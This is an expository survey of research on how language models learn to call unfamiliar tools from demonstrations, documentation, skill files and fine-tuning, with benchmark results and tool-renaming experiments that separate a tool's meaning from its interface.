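# How well language models use unfamiliar tools, and what it means to say what a new model can do

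## Tools, demonstrations and the testing of a new model

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece from the text already in its input. Its developers adjust billions of internal numbers, called weights, until the model predicts a vast body of writing well, and then train it further to follow instructions. On its own, the model can only write text. It has no access to today's weather, a company's order book or an email account. Tools can provide that access. A tool is a function outside the model, which the model calls by writing text in a set format. The result returns to the model as text.

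When a company releases a new model, people want to know what it can do, including with tools. The model may have practised with some tools many times in training, but others may be new to it, such as a booking system used only inside one hospital. A model that scores well with the tools it practised on may not do as well with the new ones.

### How a model calls a tool

The model never runs a tool itself. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for programmers from the company that makes the Claude models, the model only writes a structured request. Ordinary software then runs the operation and puts the result back into the conversation. OpenAI's *Function calling*, the matching guide from the maker of the GPT models, divides the exchange into five steps. For a user who asks about the weather in Paris, they go like this:

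1. The programmer's software sends the model the user's question together with a description of each available tool. Here there is one, `get_weather`, which takes a location.
2. The model writes a call: the tool's name and the location, Paris, in a format that software can read.
3. The software picks out the call and runs the real weather lookup.
4. The software sends everything back to the model: the tool description, the question, the call and the result, a temperature of 25 degrees.
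5. The model writes its answer, or another call, in which case the software goes round again.

A language model in a loop of this kind, which acts, sees the result and acts again, is an agent.

The description in step 1 has a standard set of parts, which Anthropic's *Define tools* lists as a name, a plain-text account of what the tool does and when to use it, a formal list of its arguments (the values a caller supplies) and, optionally, a few sample inputs. Anthropic's software turns all of this into text and adds it to the model's input.

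Hallinan, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026) write the same thing compactly in *OPAQUETOOLSBENCH*. A tool is a set $t_i = \{n_i, d_i, p_i, e_i\}$ containing a name, documentation, parameters (the arguments) and an executable function. Given a question $q$, the model $M$ produces a text $s$ with probability $P_M(s \mid q, (n_1,d_1,p_1), \dots, (n_n,d_n,p_n))$. This expression omits the function $e_i$ because the code is not in the model's input. When $s$ contains a call $c$, the software computes the result $r_i = e_i(\text{args}_i)$, and the model produces a continuation $s'$ with probability $P_M(s' \mid q, \mathcal{T}, c, r_i)$, where $\mathcal{T}$ is the whole collection of tools. The model's information about a tool can therefore come only from the text in its input and from the trained weights that determine $P_M$.

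### One invented tool and three ways to learn it

In-context learning means picking up a task from the input alone, with no change to the model's weights. In a well-known example from 2020, OpenAI gave GPT-3 the definition of an invented verb, "to farduddle", meaning to jump up and down really fast, and the model wrote a sentence about a little sister doing "crazy farduddles". The input can introduce a new tool in the same way. *ParaTool* (2026) distinguishes methods that put documentation and examples into the input from methods that train the skill into the weights.

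A made-up tool, `morv`, calculates the price of posting something abroad. It takes two arguments, `a` and `b`, and an optional third, `c`. These names give no clue to what the tool does. A user asks what it costs to send a three-kilogram box to Brazil, and the model has to get the price from `morv`.

A demonstration is a worked example of a tool in use. Suppose a model's input contains two. In the first, a customer posts a 250-gram letter to France; the call is `morv(a=250, b="FR")`, the result is 410, and the customer pays €4.10. In the second, a customer posts a 500-gram book to Japan; the call is `morv(a=500, b="JP")`, the result is 1220, and the customer pays €12.20. A reader can infer that `a` is the weight in grams, `b` is a two-letter country code and the result is the price in cents. The model then writes `morv(a=3000, b="BR")` for a three-kilogram package to Brazil and gets an error,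 because anything above two kilograms also needs `c="parcel"`. The model couldn't have learned this from the examples, since neither item was that heavy.

Documentation is a written description of what the tool does and what arguments it takes, without a worked example. For `morv`, it would need about three lines to cover the cents, the grams, the country codes and the rule for heavy parcels. If those lines are complete and accurate, a model that follows them makes the right call on the first attempt.

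Without documentation or demonstrations, the model has to learn by trial. It writes `morv(a="3 kg", b="Brazil")` and gets an error saying that `a` must be a whole number. It corrects that and gets another saying that `b` must have two letters. It then writes `morv(a=3, b="BR")`, which returns 290 without an error. A model that stops here tells the user 290 euros, or perhaps €2.90, but either way it has the price for three grams instead of three kilograms. A model that goes on to try 30, 300 and 3,000 finds that the price barely changes at the low end and that 3,000 produces an error mentioning `c`. Trial can uncover most of what the documentation would have contained, but only if wrong calls give visibly wrong results or the model keeps testing after a call that seems to work.

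Real tools have the same gaps. Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* describes a tool for filing support tickets whose formal description has a text field for the due date but doesn't specify whether to write "2024-11-06" or "Nov 6, 2024". Three sample tickets show which date format to use, how to write user numbers, and when to include contact details. In Anthropic's tests, such examples raised accuracy on complicated tool arguments from 72% to 90%. They may not help every model. OpenAI also recommends examples but warns that they can hurt reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer.

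A model learning to use a tool by trial and error depends on the error messages. Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* gives the example of a weather call without a location. The software returns a message that names the missing argument, and Claude tries again with corrections, two or three times if necessary. Few programmers would call this a hard case, since the message identifies what to fix.

Patel, Jagmohan and Vempaty (2025), in *Learning API Functionality from Demonstrations for Tool-based Agents*, found a much worse case in a simulated online shop. Half of the shop's 14 functions take an order number, which must begin with "#". A call without the sign returns only "Order not found". The researchers had OpenAI's o3-mini practise on training tasks, criticise its own calls and write guidelines from the criticism. The model sometimes marked correct order numbers as mistakes, and in two trials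 it wrote guidelines that said to leave the sign out. When the researchers added the "#" rule to the guidelines by hand, success rose from 10% to 49%.

The same researchers also compared demonstrations with documentation. They gave agents either five demonstrations of each function or the original documentation in three simulated workplaces: WorkBench (email, calendars and other office tasks), τ-Bench (the online shop) and CRMArena (customer records). The figures are average success rates over three runs.

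| Workplace | Model | Five demonstrations per function | Original documentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| WorkBench | o3-mini | 41.5% | 24.2% |
| WorkBench | GPT-4o | 17.8% | 17.3% |
| τ-Bench | o3-mini | 48.5% | 78.6% |
| τ-Bench | GPT-4o | 54.6% | 86.3% |
| CRMArena | o3-mini | 69.2% | 72.1% |
| CRMArena | GPT-4o | 66.3% | 84.5% |

Documentation worked clearly better than demonstrations in the shop, where only the documentation contained the rule about the sign. On WorkBench, demonstrations worked better for o3-mini, but Patel and colleagues suspect that the comparison overstates their benefit, because the test tasks repeat the formats of the demonstrated tasks and an agent can do fairly well by copying.

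Those models are now old. Deja (2026), in *tok*, tested four recent ones on a new plain-text notation for diagrams of business processes. Given a one-page reference, the models wrote valid text for 85.7% to 100% of 87 process descriptions, depending on the model and the set of descriptions. With short instructions and a checker that points to the faulty line, the range was 97.6% to 100%. Valid text follows the notation's rules but may still misrepresent the process. Even so, a page of good documentation and a checker with informative messages now seem to be most of what a strong model needs to use an unfamiliar format.

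### Why testers want unfamiliar tools

Success with a familiar tool may come from memory of it. Anthropic publishes its own tool formats for common jobs such as editing files or running commands, and tells programmers that Claude has trained on thousands of successful runs with those exact formats. As a result, it says, Claude calls these tools more reliably, and recovers from errors better, than it would with a custom tool that does the same thing. A high score with one of these tools reflects both practice and the ability to work out a tool from its description, in unknown proportions. A tool like `morv` removes most of the effect of practice. Qi, Ma and colleagues (2026) similarly say in *Beyond Individual Intelligence*, a survey of research on agents, that a model has to understand the documentation of an unseen tool, one kept out of training, because it has no memorised pattern of calls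 to fall back on.

A tool's name alone can strongly affect whether a model picks the right tool. *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools* (2025) gave tools meaningless names but left their descriptions intact. The share of cases in which Llama3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, picked the right tool fell from 58.1% to 31.9%. Names do not always matter so much. In *Automating Android Build Repair* (2025), an agent that repairs broken Android projects succeeded in 74.0% of cases with the ordinary tool names and 73.5% with generic labels. Masking the keywords in the descriptions had a much larger effect, reducing its success rate to 63.4%.

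No tool is completely unfamiliar. OpenAI inserts every tool description into the input in a syntax that its models have trained on, so even a tool with a new name is presented in a familiar format. `morv` relies on country codes that appear thousands of times in any model's training data. A test with an unfamiliar tool is informative only if the tester can say what was unfamiliar about it: the name, the arguments, the format of the calls or the behaviour.

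### Harness, elicitation and fine-tuning

The harness is the software around the model. It determines which tools the model has, what the model remembers between steps and how to shorten an input that has grown too long. According to Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, anyone who evaluates an agent evaluates the harness and the model together. For example, in the online shop of Patel and colleagues, GPT-4o's success rate fell from 54.6% to zero when it received fifteen demonstrations per function instead of five, because the text no longer fitted into the model's input. This result therefore does not measure how well GPT-4o learns from fifteen demonstrations.

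Elicitation is a tester's effort to get a model's best performance through prompting, tools, the harness or further training. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 with large collections of tools. The model scored 49% when every tool's description was loaded into the input at the start, and 74% when it could search for the tools it needed. The weights were the same both times, so a tester who tried only the first setup, which was the default, would have reported the lower score.

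Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. It changes the model's weights, so `morv` is no longer unfamiliar to a model fine-tuned on it. Fine-tuning can also tie a skill to the particular tools in the examples. In *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?*, Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small model on worked examples with a fixed set of tools, then replaced the tool names with random labels such as `Tool_2A3D`. The model called the wrong tools more often, and the problem grew as the fine-tuning went on.

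### No specification to test against

Programmers normally test software against a specification, a statement of what the program must do. If a postal company had ordered `morv`, the order would have fixed the units, the country codes and the rule for parcels. Each requirement would give programmers a test, and everyone could agree that a program that failed it was faulty. Developers can test an agent built for a single job in the same way. Anthropic advises teams to turn product requirements into test cases early. It cites Descript, which tests its video-editing agent on whether it leaves existing work intact, does what the user asked and does it well.

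Nobody writes such a document for a general-purpose model. Its developers train it on text from every field and on many kinds of exercises, and they discover much of what it can do after training. Testers have to choose the tasks themselves, and they can't measure performance on tasks they don't think of. Even a carefully written task can miss something. Anthropic describes a test in which Claude Opus 4.5 handled a flight booking for a simulated airline. The model found a loophole in the airline's policy and reached a better solution for the customer than the test's designers had foreseen, but it failed by the test's criteria.

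This leaves two questions. The first is how far skill with the tools a model was trained on carries over to a new one, such as `morv`, when the model is given two examples, a page of documentation or nothing at all. The second is what an answer to "what can this model do?" should contain. "It can use `morv`" could mean that the model succeeded once or nine times in ten, with or without documentation, in its developer's harness or someone else's. A person deciding whether to rely on the model needs to know these details.

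## Early tests of learning a tool from a few examples

In 2023, few language models had special training in calling tools. Researchers who wanted a model to use a search engine or a calculator usually put a few demonstrations into its input and relied on in-context learning. This method, called few-shot tool use, needed no fine-tuning, and several papers reported that it improved a model's answers. In October of that year, *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Tool-Assisted Generation Strategies* (Jacovi, Caciularu and colleagues, 2023) checked these reports with 342 experiments, most of which showed little or no gain from the tools.

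### Answering questions with and without tools

The experiments used OpenAI's GPT-3 and three Google models: Flan-UL2 and two sizes of Flan-PaLM. Each model answered questions from four existing datasets. The tool was Google Search for StrategyQA and MuSiQue, which contain factual questions that take several steps to answer. It was a calculator for GSM8K, which contains arithmetic word problems, and for DROP, which contains questions about a paragraph.

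The researchers compared five ways of connecting a model to a tool. Suppose the question is whether Muhammad Ali or Alan Turing lived longer. With SelfAsk, the model first writes a simpler question, such as how old Ali was when he died. The software looks up the answer and adds it to the text, and the model then does the same for Turing. With inline calls, the model writes something like `[Search(Ali age at death)]` in the middle of its answer. The software pauses the model, runs the search and inserts the result. With RARR, the model answers from memory first. It then writes questions to check the answer, the software searches for them, and the model edits whatever the results contradict. The other two methods are similar to these. Interleaving uses each step of the model's reasoning as a search query, and Check & Fix looks up each step after the model has written it.

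Each model also answered without tools. It either reasoned step by step in writing, or followed the SelfAsk or inline format with the tool switched off, so that it had to make up the tool's result. The researchers ran every setup with three, five and seven demonstrations. They wrote 184 new demonstrations because the models had probably seen the published ones in training.

These are the best scores of the largest model, Flan-PaLM-540B, with five demonstrations. All scores run from 0 to 100.

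| Dataset | Tool | Best score without the tool | Best score with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA | Search | 84.3 | 81.7 |
| MuSiQue | Search | 33.4 | 35.4 |
| DROP | Calculator | 75.6 | 75.2 |
| GSM8K | Calculator | 72.6 | 70.4 |

Search helped a little on MuSiQue, but tools didn't help on the other datasets. This was despite a comparison that favoured tools on the two search datasets, where the best score with search comes from eleven setups and the best score without it from three. Across all four models, a method without tools had the best average in nine of the fifteen combinations of model and dataset that produced usable scores. Some of the wins for tools were tiny, such as the smaller Flan-PaLM's average on GSM8K, which was 48.3 with the calculator and 48.2 without it. The clearest gain was GPT-3's on MuSiQue, from 29.2 to 34.3.

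Jacovi and colleagues tested whether tools help most with obscure facts and large numbers, as one would expect. They sorted the questions by how many people read the relevant Wikipedia pages and by the size of the numbers. The models did worse on rare subjects, even with tools. Only Flan-UL2 benefited from the calculator, and mostly on the easier problems.

The models called the tools in 73% to nearly 100% of answers, depending on the method, but they often called them badly. In a sample of 50 wrong answers, a wrong input to the tool caused about 60% of the errors with search and 80% of those with the calculator. In most of the others, the model drew a wrong conclusion from a correct result. Google Search caused only about 10% of the search errors.

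This is weaker evidence about unfamiliar tools than it may seem, because search engines and calculators are familiar and the models could answer many of the questions without them. Some of the questions may also have been in the training data. A right answer didn't always reflect knowledge, either. When asked whether a woman was prime minister directly before or after Stanley Baldwin, GPT-3 wrote that Margaret Thatcher came directly before him and Theresa May directly after, but then correctly answered no. Every answer on StrategyQA is yes or no, so this one gets the same credit as a well-founded answer.

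The tools were also expensive. Models read and write text in small pieces called tokens, and customers usually pay by the token. On search questions, GPT-3 read an average of 353 tokens without tools and between 1,793 and 3,839 with them, mainly because the software has to send the whole input again after each call. With Check & Fix, for example, the model reads the input once to write each step and again to check it. If the ordinary input has $n$ tokens, the answer needs $t$ calls and each result has $k$ tokens, the model reads about $t(2n + k)$ tokens. The tools multiplied the tokens read by five to ten and the tokens written by two to five, but spending more on tokens didn't reliably improve the score.

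Jacovi and colleagues also listed five pitfalls in earlier comparisons. Their own scores show how much some of them matter:

1. Researchers compare two methods that use different tools. The better score may simply come from the better search engine.
2. They compare a method only with the same format minus the tool. Flan-PaLM-540B scored 34.5 on MuSiQue with one version of inline search. That is nearly four points better than the inline format without search (30.7), but only about one point better than ordinary step-by-step reasoning (33.4).
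3. They test a single model. Another version of inline search raised GPT-3's score on MuSiQue from 30.3 to 36.7 and cut the smaller Flan-PaLM's from 22.7 to 11.7.
4. They use a single set of demonstrations. With Check & Fix, Flan-PaLM-540B scored 76.0 on DROP after three demonstrations and 45.0 after seven.
5. They leave out the cost.

In *Few-shot tool-use doesn't really work (yet)*, a May 2024 summary for Google Research, Jacovi wrote that training models to use tools looked more promising than showing them a few examples. The developers of Gemini, GPT-4 and Command-R were already training their models this way.

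### Documentation instead of demonstrations

In August 2023, two months before that paper, Hsieh, Chen and colleagues asked in *Tool Documentation Enables Zero-Shot Tool-Usage with Large Language Models* whether demonstrations were the right way to explain a tool. They had OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo write plans made up of tool calls, and varied the number of demonstrations and whether the input contained documentation. On existing benchmarks, documentation alone worked about as well as 16 demonstrations for maths questions about tables (TabMWP) and 12 demonstrations for statements about pairs of photographs (NLVRv2).

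In their most relevant experiment, they made tools that were new, at least in name, by renaming 200 commands that control Google's cloud computing service. For instance, `gcloud compute create` became `llmvm compute make`. The models then had to write the commands for 50 jobs, each needing at least two. The F1 score in the table combines the share of the required commands that a model wrote with the share of its commands that were right. A perfect score is 1.

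| What the input contained besides the question | text-davinci-002 | gpt-3.5-turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.02 | 0.13 |
| Demonstrations (best result) | 0.05 | 0.19 |
| Documentation | 0.37 | 0.45 |
| Documentation and demonstrations | 0.35 | 0.42 to 0.44 |

A handful of demonstrations can't cover 200 commands. In one job the model had to set a port number, which none of its demonstrations showed. It wrote `-P`, as in a well-known Linux command, instead of `--port`, the correct option given in the documentation. The manual was too long for the model's input, so a keyword search picked out the relevant pages for each job. Even with those pages, the model got fewer than half the commands right, and its scores fell when the documentation ran to more than about 600 words.

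These results are compatible with those of Jacovi and colleagues, who compared a model that had a tool with the same model without it. Hsieh and colleagues mainly compared two ways of explaining a tool, and documentation can be the better explanation even when the tool isn't worth having.

The only clean comparison of tools against no tools in the paper by Hsieh and colleagues agrees with Jacovi's result. On ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, step-by-step reasoning without tools scored 78.5, and tools with documentation scored 79.9. On TabMWP, tools scored 92.7 and the rival method scored 89.3, but the rival method also ran Python programs, so this wasn't a test of tools against no tools. Tools matter much more on tasks that a model can't do alone. gpt-3.5-turbo couldn't see photographs, so on NLVRv2 it depended entirely on image tools. It scored 0 without documentation or demonstrations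 and 63.4 with documentation. The cloud test was another such task, since it consisted entirely of writing the commands.

Jacovi and colleagues tested only demonstrations, so it is unclear whether documentation would have prevented the bad inputs they found. Documentation might have led to better searches, but it is hard to see what it could add for a calculator.

### Unfamiliar code libraries and an uncommon language

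In November 2023, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating In-Context Learning of Libraries for Code Generation*, put the same question to a wider range of models. Their first test used VisProg, a library of 20 functions for working with images. The models received either 20 demonstrations, a description of every function, or the functions' source code. These are their scores on GQA, a set of questions about photographs:

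| Model | Demonstrations | Descriptions | Source code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 51.1 | 52.5 | 49.1 |
| GPT-3.5 | 51.4 | 36.8 | 44.0 |
| Llama-2 | 35.8 | 24.7 | 6.9 |
| StarCoder | 32.5 | 5.3 | 27.3 |

The form of the instructions hardly mattered for GPT-4, but the weaker models needed demonstrations. Without them, StarCoder, trained mostly on code, did better with source code, and Llama-2, trained mostly on ordinary text, did better with descriptions.

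A later test by Patel, Reddy and colleagues qualifies the result of Hsieh and colleagues. Both teams tested GPT-3.5 with VisProg functions on pairs of photographs. With documentation, it scored almost the same in the two tests, 63.4 and 63.7, but with 20 demonstrations it reached 69.6 in the later one. Patel, Reddy and colleagues also note that the documentation in the earlier test contained partial examples of calls, so it wasn't pure description.

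Their second test used Isabelle, a language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check. The models had to prove 140 algebra problems after reading either eight demonstrations or a description of the twelve keywords they needed. GPT-4 proved 39.3% with demonstrations and 15.0% with descriptions. Its training data probably included Isabelle, so the researchers also replaced the keywords with random strings. GPT-4's results fell to 31.4% and 7.9%. GPT-3.5's results fell much further, from 30.0% to 9.3% with demonstrations and from 7.9% to zero with descriptions.

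Documentation was by far the better option in the cloud test but by far the worse one here, probably because the two tasks are difficult in different ways. There are 200 cloud commands, but once a model has found the right one, it can mostly copy it from the manual. The Isabelle task needs only a dozen keywords, but a proof is a long combination of them, and a list of their meanings doesn't show how to combine them. When the researchers added a few complete proofs without their problems, the models did better, with gains up to about five to seven proofs.

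A third test showed that a model may understand a new function and still not use it. The researchers took programming problems that ordinary Python can solve and told the models to use a function with a made-up name. Both GPT models solved fewer problems with this requirement. GPT-4 used the function in 83% to 90% of its programs, depending on how the researchers had explained it, and GPT-3.5 used it in 19% to 27%.

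### Examples for newer models

Developers now train models to call tools, so a current model rarely needs a demonstration just to write a valid call. The question is now what examples and documentation add to that training.

For small models, examples can still matter more than documentation. In *Meta-Tool*, Kumar (2026) tested a Llama model with 3 billion weights on four kinds of tool use. Five examples raised its average success rate from 25.5% to 47.0%, while documentation added 5 points. The examples may have mainly taught format. The second-largest gain, from 2% to 38%, came on a test with strict rules for writing calls, and every remaining failure there was a format error. On terminal commands, documentation helped more than examples, adding 10 points compared with 4. GPT-5, the large model in the comparison, averaged 59.0%.

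*ParaTool* reports that accuracy rises with the number of examples up to a point, then falls. Anthropic recommends one to five examples per tool, and only where the formal description leaves the correct usage unclear.

When Patel, Jagmohan and Vempaty had o3-mini turn its demonstrations into documentation in their simulated online shop, success fell from 48.5% to 10.4%. The generated documentation left out the "#" that order numbers need. When the researchers attached the original calls to it, success recovered to 41.0%. In their office tests, generated documentation sometimes described optional arguments as required, apparently because the demonstrations commonly included them. This happened more often when the documentation drew on more demonstrations.

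Models fail with some interfaces even when given both documentation and examples. *EsoLang-Bench* (2026) tested models on five deliberately odd programming languages, including Whitespace, whose programs contain only spaces, tabs and line breaks. The few-shot version of the test supplied documentation and three easy programs. In three of the languages, every frontier model tested scored zero, even with eight attempts at each problem. Repeated attempts show only how the models do with the inputs they were given, so they don't support the paper's conclusion that no choice of demonstrations could have helped. Still, the results were far worse than those for Deja's diagram notation, where one page of documentation was usually enough.

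### Skill files

Since late 2025, much of the written help for agents has come as skills. A skill is a folder with a file of instructions and, if needed, scripts, templates and worked examples, so it mixes documentation, demonstrations and working code. The harness lets the agent open the folder when a task calls for it. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) counted about two million entries in public collections.

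Li and colleagues tested agents on 87 specialist tasks, from analysing laboratory data to detecting intruders on a network, with and without skills written by people who knew the field. The skills had to cover a whole class of problems and couldn't contain the answer to the task. Across 18 combinations of model and harness, the skills raised the average success rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. All 18 improved, though by very different amounts.

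Strong models have less room to improve, so the researchers also calculated the share of the remaining failures that the skills removed:

$$g = \frac{p_{\text{skill}} - p_{\text{none}}}{1 - p_{\text{none}}}$$

Here $p_{\text{skill}}$ and $p_{\text{none}}$ are the success rates with and without skills. If a model goes from 50% to 75%, $g$ is one half.

| Model | Harness | Without skills | With skills | $g$ |
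|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | OpenHands | 51.5% | 67.3% | 32.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Code | 43.0% | 61.2% | 31.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | OpenHands | 42.1% | 53.1% | 19.1% |
| GLM 5.1 | OpenHands | 32.7% | 58.4% | 38.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | OpenHands | 16.0% | 20.1% | 4.9% |

Claude Opus 4.7 did about equally well in both harnesses without skills, but gained much more from them in Claude Code, Anthropic's own harness.

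In the three setups that Li and colleagues tested, skills that the agents wrote for themselves lowered the success rate by 8 to 12 points compared with having no skills. Some agents never opened the files they had written, and some followed instructions that were wrong but confidently worded. Tasks with compact or standard-length skills gained 19 to 21.5 points, while tasks with exhaustive documentation gained only 0.7 points. These were different tasks, however, so length may not fully explain the gap.

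More seriously, the organisers rejected candidate tasks on which the skills made no measurable difference. The average gain of 16.6 points therefore shows how much well-chosen skills can help, but it doesn't predict the gain from a skill picked at random.

*SWE-Skills-Bench* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 98 public skills for software engineering. The researchers had a model derive ten programming tasks from each skill, then ran every task with and without the skill in four combinations of model and harness. Across 3,920 pairs of runs, the average share of checks passed was 76.6% without the skill and 76.9% with it. They also tested whether each skill's ten results leaned in one direction more than chance would explain. By this test, four skills helped, two did harm, and 92 had no detectable effect. At the usual 5% threshold, about five of 98 skills with no effect would pass the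 test by chance, so some of these six may be flukes.

At least one skill probably helped, the one for `viper`, a library that manages a program's settings. It raised the share of checks passed from 59.6% to 77.3%, with gains in all four setups. The tasks required this library, but in half the runs without the skill, the agent wrote its own substitute. The worst skill, for a Python technique, lowered the pass rate by 17 points because agents followed its templates even where they conflicted with the task's instructions, for example by putting files in the wrong place.

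Han and colleagues also found that 40 of the 98 skills changed from helpful to harmful, or the reverse, when the same model ran in a different harness. They conclude that a skill's value depends on the setup. That may be true, but skills with no effect would also switch about half the time by chance.

The results of the two benchmarks are compatible if skills help mainly when they supply something the model doesn't know and the task doesn't state. The tasks of Han and colleagues came with detailed acceptance criteria, and the agents already passed three quarters of the checks. In SkillsBench, software engineering gained only 11.6 points, against 28.8 for natural science, where models have probably seen fewer worked procedures in training. In neither test did the agent have to choose from a large, untidy collection of skills or work with memories of earlier jobs, as agents often do in practice.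 *SkillBuffBench* (2026) proposes a test of both, but only its design has been published so far.

It isn't clear whether weaker or stronger models benefit more from skills. In *Evolving to Match Capabilities* (2026), skills raised the scores of strong and mid-level models by up to 31.1 points and barely changed those of weak models. But the researchers had selected 103 cases in which the skill helped the better models clearly more than the weak ones, and this selection accounts for part of the contrast. *A Framework for Evaluating Agentic Skills at Scale* (2026) reports that cheap models with skills routinely match expensive models without them. In that test, the agent was told in advance which skill was relevant, and another language model graded the work.

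The same paper gives an example of a skill correcting an agent's outdated knowledge. Hugging Face, a website that distributes AI models, has changed the commands in its command-line tool. The agent used `hf models list` to list the available models when it had the skill, but wrote `huggingface-cli list` when it didn't. The grading scheme required the new command by name, so the agent earned more points with the skill, whether or not the old command would have worked.

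## Renaming the tools to see what an agent has learned

An agent that writes `huggingface-cli list` after the command has changed may still understand what the command is for and only remember an outdated name. If a test keeps the original names, its score can't distinguish knowing what a tool is for from knowing its name. Researchers can separate the two by changing the names and leaving everything else the same.

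This matters most for agents fine-tuned on recordings. Software records a strong model's actions and their results as it works through many tasks, and a smaller model then trains to reproduce the successful runs. *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two things the smaller model may learn. One is a tool's meaning, which is what the tool does and when to use it. The other is the interface, for example that the text `click[` usually comes next on a shopping page. Either can produce a high score on a test with the same interface as the recordings, but only the meaning is useful when the interface changes.

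### Synonyms and symbols

Their test, PIPE (Perturb Interface Protocol for Evaluation), renames the actions in existing test environments. Software shows the agent the new names and translates its calls back into the old ones. The tasks stay the same, as do the actions' effects and descriptions. If the agent uses an old name, the software rejects the call.

Each environment has two renamed versions. One uses synonyms, which still suggest what each action does, and the other uses meaningless symbols, so the agent has to rely on the descriptions.

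| Environment | Original name | Synonym | Symbol |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | `go to` | `navigate to` | `z1` |
| ALFWorld | `take` | `grab` | `z2` |
| SciWorld (simple science experiments) | `pour` | `decant` | `z19` |
| WebShop (an online shop) | `click` | `press` | `z2` |

If $s_0$ is the score with the original names, $s_1$ the score with synonyms and $s_2$ the score with symbols, the average change is

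$$\Delta = \frac{s_1 + s_2}{2} - s_0$$

A negative $\Delta$ means that renaming lowered the score. The largest drop was for AgentLM-14b, a Llama 2 model fine-tuned on recordings from the same family of environments. On WebShop, where the only actions are searching and clicking, it scored 61.2 with the original names, 4.44 with synonyms and 3.08 with symbols. The average of the last two is 3.76, so $\Delta = 3.76 - 61.2 = -57.44$. The renamed shop was still usable, since GPT-3.5 scored 46 with the original names, 56.4 with synonyms and 50.5 with symbols.

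### Scores before and after fine-tuning

Gu and colleagues tested agents in 16 environments, six from the AgentBench collection and ten from AgentGym. The AgentGym results are more informative because the researchers fine-tuned four small models themselves and tested each one before and after. Renaming the tools lowered the average score across the four models and ten environments by 1.9 points before fine-tuning and by 8.1 points after.

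The next table shows three environments in which fine-tuning raised the scores with the original names. The scores for new names are averages over synonyms and symbols.

| Environment | Model | Original names, before | Original names, after | New names, before | New names, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | Qwen3-8B | 10.8 | 86.4 | 13.9 | 82.6 |
| WebShop | Gemma3-4B | 28.3 | 85.8 | 13.8 | 62.8 |
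| SciWorld | Qwen3-8B | 60.1 | 86.2 | 53.0 | 63.3 |
| SciWorld | Gemma3-4B | 48.3 | 82.2 | 41.8 | 52.1 |
| ALFWorld | Qwen3-8B | 46.0 | 51.0 | 49.5 | 37.0 |
| ALFWorld | Gemma3-4B | 7.5 | 30.5 | 6.0 | 7.5 |

In WebShop, Qwen3-8B kept most of its gains from the recordings after the renaming. In SciWorld, it gained 26 points with the original names but only 10 with the new ones. In ALFWorld, fine-tuning raised its score by 5 points with the original names but lowered it by 12.5 points with the new ones.

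The fine-tuned agents kept using the tools' old names. In one WebShop run, an agent wrote `click[delft]` and received an error message with instructions to use `press` instead, but its next call was `click[xx-large]`. In SciWorld, Gemma3-4B made almost no calls with old names before fine-tuning and 13 to 14 per task after it.

There are exceptions on both sides. GPT-5-mini, which had no fine-tuning on these recordings, scored 36.2 with the original names in AgentBench's version of WebShop and 34.2 with synonyms, but only 1.25 with symbols. In AgentGym's version, it fell from 21.9 to about 7 with either kind of new name. Some fine-tuned agents did not get worse. In a database environment, AgentLM-14b scored about 38 with all three sets of names, and the smaller AgentLM-7b improved. Greater size did not prevent a drop in the much larger AgentLM-70b, which fell from 42 to 2 with synonyms and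 13.3 with symbols.

Agent-FLAN's developers tried to avoid overfitting to one format, and its scores barely fell in five of the six AgentBench environments. But some of those scores were already low, with 0 in ALFWorld and 2.5 on questions about a knowledge graph. In WebShop, its score fell from 46.1 to 13.6 and 0.

Fine-tuning on the recordings lowered the score even with the original names in 18 of the 40 combinations of model and AgentGym environment. Qwen3-14B's score on the word game Wordle, for example, fell from 100 to 32. Some of these environments are also very small. The film and weather environments have 20 tasks each, so a single task is worth five points.

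Gu and colleagues suggest that a model tends to memorise names when it has to learn many tools from limited recordings. This explanation fits the results in SciWorld, where they renamed 26 actions, and ALFWorld, where they renamed 13. It also fits the small losses in TextCraft, a crafting game with three actions, but not AgentLM's collapse in WebShop, which has only two actions. A small set of actions may also make it easier to guess the right one after an error.

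### Measuring the preference for old names

An agent may cope with new names and still prefer the old ones. To measure this preference, Gu and colleagues offered both names at once, such as `go to` and `navigate to`, as two ways of doing the same thing. They then counted how often the agent used each. Their measure, Interface Reliance (IR), starts from a ratio for each task $k$:

$$r_k = \frac{a_k+\alpha}{b_k+\alpha}$$

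Here $a_k$ is the number of calls with the original name and $b_k$ the number with the synonym. The constant $\alpha$, set to 1, prevents division by zero. IR is the geometric mean of the ratios over all $K$ tasks:

$$\mathrm{IR} = \left(r_1 \times r_2 \times \cdots \times r_K\right)^{1/K}$$

An IR of 1 means the agent had no preference, and an IR of 3 means it used the original names about three times as often in a typical task.

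A geometric mean keeps a few long tasks from dominating the result. Suppose an agent makes one call with the synonym in a short task and 20 calls with the original name in a long one. The two ratios are $(0+1)/(1+1) = 0.5$ and $(20+1)/(0+1) = 21$. Their ordinary average is 10.75, nearly all of it from the long task, while their geometric mean is $\sqrt{0.5 \times 21} \approx 3.2$. The researchers also ran each test twice with the names in opposite orders, in case agents favour whichever comes first.

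In SciWorld, fine-tuning raised Gemma3-4B's IR from 0.88 to 7.69 and Qwen3-8B's from 0.53 to 2.65. AgentLM had the highest IR, 15.5, in AgentBench's version of ALFWorld. That test renamed the labels `THOUGHT` and `ACTION`, which the agent writes before each thought and action, not the names of household actions. The 15.5 therefore reflects a formatting habit more than a preference for particular tools.

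In WebShop, AgentLM's IR was close to 1, which Gu and colleagues interpret as a weak preference. But a weak preference is hard to reconcile with the collapse of AgentLM's score there. One possible explanation is that an agent that makes no usable calls also gets an IR of 1, since both counts are zero. The new instructions may instead have disrupted something other than the choice of name.

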